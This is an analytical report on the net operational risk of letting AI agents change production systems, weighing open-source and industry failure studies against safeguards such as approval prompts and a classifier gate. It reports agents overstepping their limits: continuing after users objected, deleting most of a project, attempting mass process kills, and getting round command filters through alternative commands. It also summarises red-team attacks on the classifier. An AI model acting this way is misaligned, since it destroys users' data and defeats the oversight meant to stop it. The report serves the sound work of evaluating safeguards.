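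The 0.9 figure is a reasonable guide for an agent with operational access only if somebody checks the agent's actions about as carefully as Google's reviewers check code. An agent that acts alone skips the review in which Google's engineers raised those objections, so its results might be closer to the build failures. Approving a command during an outage is a different task from reviewing code, and experiments on approval prompts test it more directly.

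### Agents and people in open-source projects

Three of the four open-source studies below draw on AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Because these studies share so much data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies with separate samples.

#### Breaking changes

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' and people's edits in Python projects, looking for changes to a program's public interface, such as a renamed function, that could stop other software from working with it. The study counted each edit to one file in one commit (a saved step in the work) as a patch.

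| Kind of work | Agents' patches with a potential breaking change | People's patches with a potential breaking change |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than people at building software and riskier at maintaining it. Performance improvements, which the paper groups with building, don't fit this conclusion well, because the agents' failure rate on them was more than four times the human rate.

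The overall gap is hard to interpret because the human pull requests were much bigger, with about 36 patches each compared with about five for the agents. Agents introduced a potential breaking change in 11.3% of pull requests, and people in 21.2%. People who reorganise a large project may also break an interface on purpose and warn users about it, and the detection program can't distinguish this from a mistake. Two reviewers each confirmed that the interface had changed in about 95% of a sample of 94 detections, but this doesn't show that anything stopped working.

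Chores and refactoring are more relevant to operations than new features are. Updating a dependency or a build setting requires knowing what else relies on the old version, and so does changing a live configuration. A company shouldn't assume from the 3.45% that agents are safer at this kind of work.

#### Reverts

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) compared agents' commits with human commits in the same projects.

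| Study | Agent | Agent's revert rate | People's revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Cursor | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan | Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

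The human rates differ about tenfold between the studies, partly because they count different things. Kraishan searched for reverts among all later commits to the file that the pull request changed most. This would apparently include reverts of other people's work on that file, which would inflate the rates for files that change often.

In Kraishan's data, only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ from the human rate by more than chance would easily explain. The five agents' pooled revert rate is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but this average depends almost entirely on Codex, which wrote about three quarters of the agents' pull requests in this comparison. Without Codex, the pooled rate is about 13.0%, slightly above the human rate.

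Codex's advantage may come partly from where people used it. The human pull requests came from 810 projects that also had agent activity, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those projects, so at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes in the revert comparison must have come from other projects. If those other projects rarely revert changes, Codex would have a low revert rate there whatever the quality of its code.

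#### Bugs

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, matched the two groups more closely, comparing 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people in the same Python projects and periods. For each later bug fix, they traced the repaired lines back to the commit that had last changed them and treated that commit as the source of the bug.

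The study divided each project's period of agent use into quarters. Agents had a lower rate of bug-inducing pull requests than people in all four, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and very small even then. The method used to trace bugs to commits is unreliable. In an earlier test, 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it flagged 67% of the commits that had. If such errors affect both groups equally, they would make the difference between agents and people look smaller than it is.

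Khosravani and Mockus used a simpler measure. For each bug that a person fixed, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to that file. Claude Code had made that commit 0.33 times as often as its share of commits would predict, OpenHands 0.38 times and Aider 0.56 times. But the measure counts only bugs that people fixed, and Claude Code probably fixed some of its own. Bug fixes made up 55% of its commits, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects.

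Comparisons of merged work also exclude whatever reviewers rejected. In the projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged about 85% of human pull requests. Their model estimates merge rates of 84% for Claude Code, 74% for Codex and 43% for Devin. Merged Devin changes had therefore passed a much stricter selection than merged human ones, so similar bug rates after merging don't imply that Devin's proposals were as safe as human ones.

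### Stability and incidents across organisations

Studies of whole organisations are less favourable to AI. In DORA's 2025 survey, teams that used more AI tended to have less stable software delivery, according to Google Cloud. Google Cloud attributes this to AI increasing the number of changes, which leads to instability if a company lacks strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback.

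TechTarget reports that the survey had about 5,000 respondents and that DORA expressed its results in standard deviations. These show how far heavier AI users are from the average, relative to the normal variation among teams. They can't be converted into extra incidents per thousand changes, so they can't be used directly in the risk formula. Respondents may also blame AI for instability that has other causes.

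#### The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request

The most alarming figure comes from *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) by Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. It draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams went from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier level. Faros has a commercial interest in finding a problem because it offers customers a deeper version of its analysis, but that doesn't make the figure wrong.

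Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. It reported a result only if at least six companies had data and the correlation with AI use was statistically significant. Comparing each team with itself removes the effect of many lasting differences between companies. But AI use mostly rose over these two years, so Faros was largely comparing earlier quarters with later ones. Better incident logging, a growing customer base or staff cuts could all have contributed to the differences it found.

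Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* interprets the rise as a more than threefold increase in the probability that a merged change causes a production incident. The ratio alone can't show that, because it also includes incidents that no code change caused, such as those from traffic surges, hardware failures and faults in other companies' services. Faros also found that bugs per pull request rose by only 28%, according to its summary, which seems too small an increase to have tripled incidents by itself.

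Averaging could also exaggerate the increase. Suppose two teams each merge 100 pull requests per quarter. One goes from 1 incident to 5, a rise of 400%, and the other goes from 10 to 9, a fall of 10%. The average change is a rise of 195%, but total incidents rise only 27%, from 11 to 14. If Faros's headline figure averages teams' percentage changes, a few teams that started with almost no incidents could account for much of it.

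The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It attributes the 242% rise in incidents per pull request to DORA and also cites a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. If both figures described the same teams in total, pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but Faros found that merged pull requests per developer rose by 16%. The figures could still be compatible if they cover different teams or give small teams as much weight as large ones, but then the 242.7% wouldn't describe the change in total incidents.

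Data from DX, another company that sells engineering analytics, suggest that a tripling isn't typical. DX's *state of ai impact in engineering q2 report* says that change failure rates had become more volatile, with many organisations three percentage points above or below a 4% benchmark. Tripling a 4% rate would give 12%, far above that range. This is only a rough check, because change failure rates and incidents per pull request are different measures. DX believes AI amplified the volatility but didn't create it.

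Independent agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros's data, so the increase in incidents mostly concerns people who write code with AI tools and submit it themselves. The open-source studies, by contrast, cover changes that agents wrote. Multiplying a company's human failure rate by 3.4 would therefore not give a valid estimate of the risk of an operations agent.

### Can both sets of results be right?

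If agents take over the easy work, they can have a lower failure rate than people even while a company's total failures increase. In the invented example below, when people make the changes, 1% of easy ones and 6% of hard ones fail. Agents then take over 600 of the easy changes and fail at them more often than people did.

| Who makes the changes | Changes | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
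| **Before agents** | | | |
| People, easy changes | 800 | 1.0% | 8 |
| People, hard changes | 200 | 6.0% | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2.0% | 20 |
| **With agents** | | | |
| Agents, easy changes | 600 | 1.5% | 9 |
| People, easy changes | 200 | 1.0% | 2 |
| People, hard changes | 200 | 6.0% | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2.3% | 23 |

After agents replace people on some changes, people fail on 14 of their 400 changes, or 3.5%, and agents fail on 1.5% of theirs. Comparing the two groups would make agents look much safer, even though replacing people with agents has increased failures by 15%.

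There is some evidence of this sorting. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly use agents for repetitive, well-structured tasks, and Kraishan suggests that the agents' good results may come from working on bounded, well-specified tasks. Matching pull requests by project and date doesn't solve the problem, because an easy and a hard task can arise in the same project on the same day.

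The kind of work an agent does also depends on how people deploy it. Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its direct commits. Even a comparison limited to one agent can therefore mix different kinds of work. The most useful comparisons look within one kind of work, and Ferdous and colleagues found in such a comparison that agents did worse at maintenance.

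#### Larger and more numerous changes

Larger changes could explain part of the rise in incidents per pull request. If AI combines three small changes into one large one, the total number of incidents can stay the same while incidents per change triple. Faros found that the average pull request grew by 51%. Dividing the growth in incidents per pull request by the growth in size still gives about 2.3 times as many incidents per line of code, so size can't explain the whole rise.

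The volume of changes can't directly explain Faros's figure, which is already divided by the number of pull requests. It matters more for DORA's result and for the total number of outages. If a company replaced its human-written changes with twice as many AI-generated ones, and engineers reverted them at 0.9 times the rate of the human-written ones, as at Google, it would still have 80% more reverts. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to such a rise in volume by reviewing its controls and changing its testing, monitoring and capacity for rolling changes back.

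More changes can also make each change riskier, because two changes that work separately may fail together. Ten changes released together form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so the number of pairs per change roughly doubles. This fits Google Cloud's report that teams with loosely connected systems benefited from AI, while those with tightly connected systems saw little or no gain. Attributing each failure to a single author works badly when the failure comes from a combination of changes. The added risk was probably small in Faros's data, where merged pull requests per developer rose only 16%.

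#### Strained reviewers

Google's low revert rate may depend on extensive code review. If AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many blocking threads as human-written ones throughout the year, their growing share would have increased the average number of threads per C++ change by about 23%. If the number of changes also doubled, reviewers would have about two and a half times as many threads to handle. A company that copies Google's use of AI without making time for the extra review shouldn't expect a similarly low revert rate.

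Many companies seem to be short of review capacity. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that software teams describe pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability. Faros found that the median time in review rose by 441% and that 31% more pull requests were merged without any review.

That 31% is a relative increase, and it probably explains only a small part of the incidents. If the share of pull requests that skip review rose from 10% to 13%, incidents per change would rise by only about 15%, even if each unreviewed change caused ten times as many incidents as a reviewed one. Hurried reviews could do more damage than missing ones, and queue length doesn't measure how carefully reviewers read each change.

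At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of reverts didn't rise even though people reviewed less. But extra faults may have caused incidents that people didn't fix with a revert.

One advantage of Faros's approach is that it includes any harm caused when reviewers busy with AI-written changes check human-written ones less carefully. A direct comparison of AI-written and human-written changes would miss that harm.

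#### What remains

Size, volume and missing reviews together could roughly double incidents per pull request. This generous estimate assumes that incidents grow in proportion to both size and volume, and it uses the invented share of unreviewed changes above. If incidents per pull request rose to 3.4 times their earlier level, a factor of about 1.7 would remain unexplained. Worse code could be the cause, but so could hurried reviews, better incident logging or the way Faros calculates averages.

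Comparisons of individual changes are also confounded, because some of the work counted as human is probably AI-written. Khosravani and Mockus identified about 850,000 commits by Claude Code in one snapshot, but a search for the agent's own account found only 3.3% of them. Other tools leave no trace in the commit. Counting AI work as human would usually make any difference between the groups look smaller, whichever group had the higher failure rate.

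The comparisons of individual changes are fairly good evidence that reviewed AI code doesn't fail much more often than reviewed human code on the tasks people choose to give AI. They don't justify assuming that agents would do as well on the tasks people still do themselves. The organisation-level results are a credible warning that total failures can rise anyway, but Faros's figure is too hard to interpret to use as an estimate of the increase.

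Both sets of results are also ageing. Kraishan's pull requests date from July 2025 or earlier and Faros's analysis from March 2026, and some measures have improved since then. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analysed more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. Success rates on main branches, the shared versions of the code, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken branches sooner. These runs happen before software reaches customers, so they don't show whether production incidents also fell.

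## What scoping, review and constraints catch and what they cost

Google's engineers review AI-generated code before release, but nobody reviews a command before it runs on a live server unless the company arranges it. Review is one of several safeguards that lower different terms of the risk formula.

| Safeguard | How it works | Term it mainly lowers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The system refuses actions the agent has no right to take | Probability of a harmful action | Setup, and repairs the agent can't finish |
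| Sandbox | The operating system confines the agent to certain files and network addresses | Severity | Setup, and little use for changes to the live system |
| Rate limit | A program caps how much the agent can change per minute | Severity | Slower large repairs |
| Rollback | The system keeps an earlier state and can return to it | Severity | Storage, and regular tests that recovery works |
| Approval of each action | A person allows or refuses every command | Gate miss rate | Staff time and waiting |
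| Review of a plan | A person approves the intended steps before the agent starts | Probability of a harmful action | Staff time, and plans that don't fit what the agent finds |
| Classifier | A program, here another language model, blocks commands it judges dangerous | Gate miss rate | Blocked repairs and computing |

### Limits that work without a reviewer

Narrow permissions prevent an action, so nobody has to judge it, but they have to block every route to the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 77 of these, a rule covered the agent's built-in tools but not the commands it could type, so an agent barred from deleting a file with its file tool could still use the ordinary delete command. In 52, a filter checked the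 wording of a command but not its effect. An agent blocked from using the delete command could, for example, delete the file with a one-line Python program. A company can avoid both problems by restricting the database account or the files themselves.

When an agent with tight permissions needs access that nobody foresaw, either it has to wake an engineer, which increases losses from slow recovery, or somebody loosens the permissions. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who switched off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

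A sandbox limits the damage from whatever the agent does inside it. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions inside the boundary. Anthropic also warns that a sandboxed agent can still change any project files it can write to, and can leak data if it has network access. For operations work, a sandbox is most useful when the agent investigates a copy, as in the SQLite recovery in InfraBench. An agent that has to repair the live database must reach outside the sandbox, which gives no protection against a mistake in that step.

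Rate limits give people time to stop an agent before a mistake spreads. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents, describes incidents in which agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react. Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong log files on 200 servers, and an alarm goes off after ten minutes. At one server per second, the agent finishes long before the alarm, but at one every five minutes, it has damaged only two or three servers by then. The slower limit would also make a correct repair of all 200 take nearly 17 hours, so a company would want a higher limit for actions it can easily undo.

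Extra time helps only if somebody can stop the agent. In the same study, the most common intervention failure among agents with less autonomy was that the agent continued after the user objected (25 of 42 cases). A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access rather than rely on the agent to obey a message.

Ordinary automation needs rate limits too. During a long outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025, faulty health checks repeatedly took working load-balancer capacity out of service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the company is adding a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove. Limits can also disrupt service. In the same outage, engineers slowed incoming requests so that a separate overloaded system could recover, and many customers who tried to start new servers got errors as a result.

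Rollback makes damage less severe by making it recoverable. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the reports they studied with a known outcome involved harm that nobody could fully undo. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

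Staging works less well for a live service, because a repair has to take effect before it helps anyone. Customers then add new data, so returning a shop's database to its state an hour ago discards an hour of orders. Rolling back also can't retrieve a password that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

### What people catch when they approve each command

Approval of each action is the safeguard most like ordinary supervision. The agent shows a command and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, tested how well this works before replacing it as the default for most individual and team customers. It reports the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

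In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its classifier on the same commands.

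The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This decline is an example of approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless requests stop reading them. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous. The experiment is better evidence because every tester saw a command they should have refused. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

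*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Approval prompts are often uninformative. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in use.

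#### Why catch rates differ so much

People can do far better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

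The conditions were much easier than in Anthropic's study. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, each prompt explained the action in plain language, and the average participant spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18 decisions, which left little time to get tired. An operations agent that issues hundreds of mostly harmless commands is closer to the coding sessions, so 59.6% is probably too optimistic for it. On the other hand, some of Yan's participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted one. Few people want a clearly dangerous command, so reviewers might catch those more often.

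Yan also tested a model that selected which actions to refer to a person. It referred all seven out-of-bounds actions, but people approved 46% of them. A company that uses a classifier only to decide when to ask an engineer therefore still depends on how carefully the engineer reviews the request.

Reviewers with more time can catch subtler faults, though still not most of them. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five, so asking them whether they were sure would have revealed little.

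Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. They fixed only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that seeing an agent fail makes people more careful only very briefly.

Better displays may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

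Approvals can take up a lot of staff time even when each one is quick. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that speed, if each of the 1,500 monthly changes in the invented example needed 20 approvals, staff would spend more than 66 hours a month on them, and the agent would have to wait for each one. More careful approval would take many times longer.

### Reviewing a plan

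An agent can write out its plan and ask for approval once, instead of asking before each command. This lets a reviewer catch a wrong goal before any command runs, and reviewing one plan for five minutes is easier than reviewing 60 commands for five seconds each.

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. People clearly engage more with plans. But a user may reject a safe plan because it's too complicated or not what they had in mind, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans. That rate can't be determined from this study because Anthropic didn't report an experiment with planted dangerous plans.

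A plan also leaves out details that the agent discovers later. An engineer might reasonably approve "drop the idle replication slot" before the agent has looked up which slot is idle, and the agent could then drop the wrong one. Plan review therefore works best if the plan must name its targets and a program blocks any command that touches anything else.

### A classifier as the gate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of its classifier, a separate language model that was given the user's messages and the agent's commands. It wasn't given the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't use them to get a command approved. Reading files and editing code inside the project didn't go through the classifier.

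The model checked the other actions in two stages. A quick first stage blocked anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsidered only those blocks:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but missed more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to exceed its authority, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier version of the classifier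 had a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Long repairs are more likely to run into a false block. At a rate of 0.4% per action, a repair with 50 independent actions has an 18% chance of at least one. The agent usually tries another approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to a person, or stops if it is running unattended. If it stops partway through an overnight repair, it could leave a database half restored.

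In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers also did worse on the commands the classifier missed, stopping only 5% of those 116, compared with about 15% of the commands it caught.

#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session's harm from 0 to 10, where 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

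These percentages can't be converted into harm per session. Suppose the safety system flagged 100 of 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 300 of 10,000 with the classifier. There would then be about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with the classifier, so the classifier would have no advantage. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and people who chose the classifier may have been doing different work.

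The classifier has prevented at least one large operational accident inside Anthropic. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic's tests against attacks are less informative about accidents. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them before improvements and 7% after. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant malicious instructions succeeded against Claude models with the classifier on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the classifier had very few successful attacks left to stop.

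#### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer the classifier, which lets agents work longer without interruption. That motive may have influenced which comparisons the company made, but it doesn't account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%. A gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment.

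The testers had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own systems. An engineer who would have to restore the database would probably read more carefully, at least for the first few prompts. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so we can't infer much from either result about whether people would catch a plausible command aimed at the wrong server.

The study's biggest limitation as evidence on net operational risk is that both arms used an agent. It shows which gate works better once a company has deployed an agent, but it does not directly test whether people doing the work themselves would have caused less harm. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

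### The invented month with these catch rates

The invented example in the section on calculating net risk assumed that a gate catches 60% of the agents' faulty changes. Replacing this with the two measured rates gives:

| | Faulty changes stopped | Loss from routine incidents | Loss from destroyed data | Total monthly loss in service-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, original gate | 60% | 360 | 300 | 660 |
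| Agents, approval as in the experiment | 13.6% | 778 | 300 | 1,078 |
| Agents, classifier | 89% | 99 | 300 | 399 |
| People, no new gate | – | 400 | 40 | 440 |

With human approval, the same agents more than double the loss, but with the classifier they reduce it slightly, so whether they add risk depends on which gate is used.

The transfer is only illustrative. Most faulty changes in the example are ordinary mistakes, such as a timeout that is too short. A classifier designed to stop destructive commands would miss many of these, so its catch rate for them could be far below 89%. The table may also overstate the harm from destroyed data, which it keeps at the original level. If the classifier stopped 89% of data-destroying changes too, and the original gate had stopped 60%, the agents' total would fall to about 182 hours.

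A gate that interrupts less can also increase exposure. According to Anthropic, Team and Enterprise users who adopted the classifier submit about 25% more pull requests. If agents made 25% more changes in the example, their total with the classifier would rise from 399 to 499 hours, above the 440 for people. Whether that counts as added risk depends on whether the extra changes are useful work that people would otherwise have done.

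People could use the classifier too, as they could the original gate. If it worked equally well on their commands, their total would fall to 84 hours.

### Monitoring and lost skill

Poor human review is an old problem in automated plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's job harder because it leaves them to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs, both of which people do badly.

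Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this decline in attention, though it was measured over prompts rather than minutes.

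A reviewer may also know too little to check an agent's decision. A company automates a decision because a machine can make it faster and with more information, then asks a person to check it, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". An agent may read thousands of log lines before it proposes one command. An engineer who sees only the command can judge whether it looks acceptable, but can't check in ten seconds whether the logs justify it.

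Taking over is harder still, because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have lost some of the skill needed to run the system, and usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator also lacks a current picture of the system. An engineer woken by an agent at 3 a.m. has no time to build one, whereas Bainbridge noted that operators in manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

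Lost skill therefore belongs in the term for slow recovery. Suppose agents repair 18 of the example's 20 monthly outages from outside causes and leave two to engineers. If lack of practice makes the engineers take twice as long, the loss from those two rises from 40 to 80 service-hours. That increase is modest, but it could be larger in practice because the outages an agent can't fix are likely to be the long ones. Most of the effect would not show up in a first-year trial, because today's engineers learned their trade before agents took over the routine work.

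Bainbridge suggested having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. Software companies can arrange such practice more easily than power stations can, by having engineers do some routine repairs by hand or by injecting faults into a test system. The staff hours this takes are part of the cost of using agents. Her argument is based on industrial control and aviation, so it leaves open how quickly engineers lose database skills.

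### What infrastructure engineers will accept

Engineers who run live systems have so far been wary of giving agents control. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, analysed a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers, 101 of whom wrote substantive answers about infrastructure and operations. These engineers wanted AI to gather evidence during incidents, tune alerts and explain failed deployments, but not to change production without human oversight, even to roll back a release. One wrote that "AI is not a system administrator" and should only read and alert.

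The survey asked developers what they did not want AI to handle, which invites them to name limits. It is also more than a year old, and agents have improved a lot since then. But better models alone may not change developers' minds. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers set limits even on tasks they thought AI could plausibly do, because they wanted to remain accountable for them.

Operators who distrust an automated system can perform worse with it than without it. Bainbridge described a study in which this happened with computer assistance, because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. A company that forces an agent on reluctant engineers could end up paying for the agent and for the engineers' time doing the same work.

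The human gate that engineers demand conflicts with the evidence on command approval only if it covers every command. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,500 monthly changes accounted for all the data loss. An engineer who handles those 50 sees two or three per working day, far fewer than the 50 prompts after which testers caught almost nothing. Some of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed prefer to carry out deletions themselves. If engineers made those 50 changes at their usual failure rates and the classifier checked the rest, the total in the example would be about 176 service-hours. At half an hour per change, this would take 25 staff-hours a month and keep the engineers in practice on the work where a mistake is hardest to undo.

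## Reports from companies and public incidents

Most public knowledge about agents changing production systems comes from companies' accounts of their own deployments and from news stories about accidents. Companies rarely write up failed pilots, and deployments that run without accidents seldom make the news. Suppose 200 companies give agents operational access and 10 of them lose data as a result. If the press reports eight of those losses and five of the other 190 companies publish good results, the public sees eight losses and five successes. Only 5% of the companies had a loss, but nobody could work that out from the 13 reports.

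### Network repairs at Microsoft Azure

Malik, who works at Microsoft Azure Networking, describes agents that repair routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls in a cloud network with millions of customers. For well-understood failures, the agents resolved over 90% of incidents without human help. They made an unnecessary repair in less than 5% of cases, and none of these repairs affected customers. The system automatically rolled back a "small percentage" of repair attempts, always within its time limit.

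These results are encouraging because the agents act on a live system, often without approval. But the 90% success rate covers only selected work. The agents earn autonomy separately for each category of incident, and the system demotes them in any category where they fail too often. An intake agent also decides whether the system can handle each new incident. This is sensible engineering, but it removes the agents' weak areas from the statistics. Suppose agents try ten categories with 100 incidents each, and resolve 95% of incidents in six categories and 50% in the other four. Their overall rate is 77%, but after the system demotes them in those four, the company can truthfully report 95%.

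The same selection could exaggerate the gain in speed. Malik compares the incidents that agents handled alone with a "human-driven baseline" but doesn't say which incidents the baseline includes. If it includes the hard ones, part of the fall from hours to minutes comes from the agents handling easier incidents.

Malik also doesn't define a "critical incident". The rollbacks and needless repairs show that some wrong actions reached the live network, but the system undid them or the network kept working despite them. Even with a definition, the absence of critical incidents would be hard to interpret without the number of repairs. Malik doesn't report how often engineers made needless repairs either, so the agents could be better than engineers (if the engineers' rate was 8%, for example) or worse (if it was 1%).

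An agent's mistakes also do relatively little harm in networks. Before each repair, Malik's system checks that spare equipment can carry the traffic, so an unnecessary router restart may go unnoticed. A company with one main database server has no such spare capacity, so its agent's needless repairs may do more harm.

### A runbook assistant at AWS

In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) of AWS studied an agent that only gives advice. It helped eight on-call engineers who run a data reporting service. When a ticket came in, it read the team's runbook, searched the logs and posted its advice, usually within about 36 seconds. In the second half of the study, it also compared its advice with what the engineers had done and suggested additions to the runbook.

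D'Antonio and Xie conclude that the team resolved incidents faster "without sacrificing safety". Adding up their weekly figures gives a different picture:

| | First phase, 8 weeks | Second phase, 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets from automatic alarms | 68 | 135 |
| Average time open | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Tickets from customers | 9 | 20 |
| Average time open | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |

Both kinds of ticket stayed open slightly longer in the second phase. The impression of progress comes mostly from the first phase, when the average time alarm tickets stayed open fell from 12.9 days in week three to 0.7 days in week eight. In week seven of the second phase, the average was back up to 8.8 days. The agent was active from the start, so the study has no period without it for comparison. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that they would need a much longer study to determine its effect.

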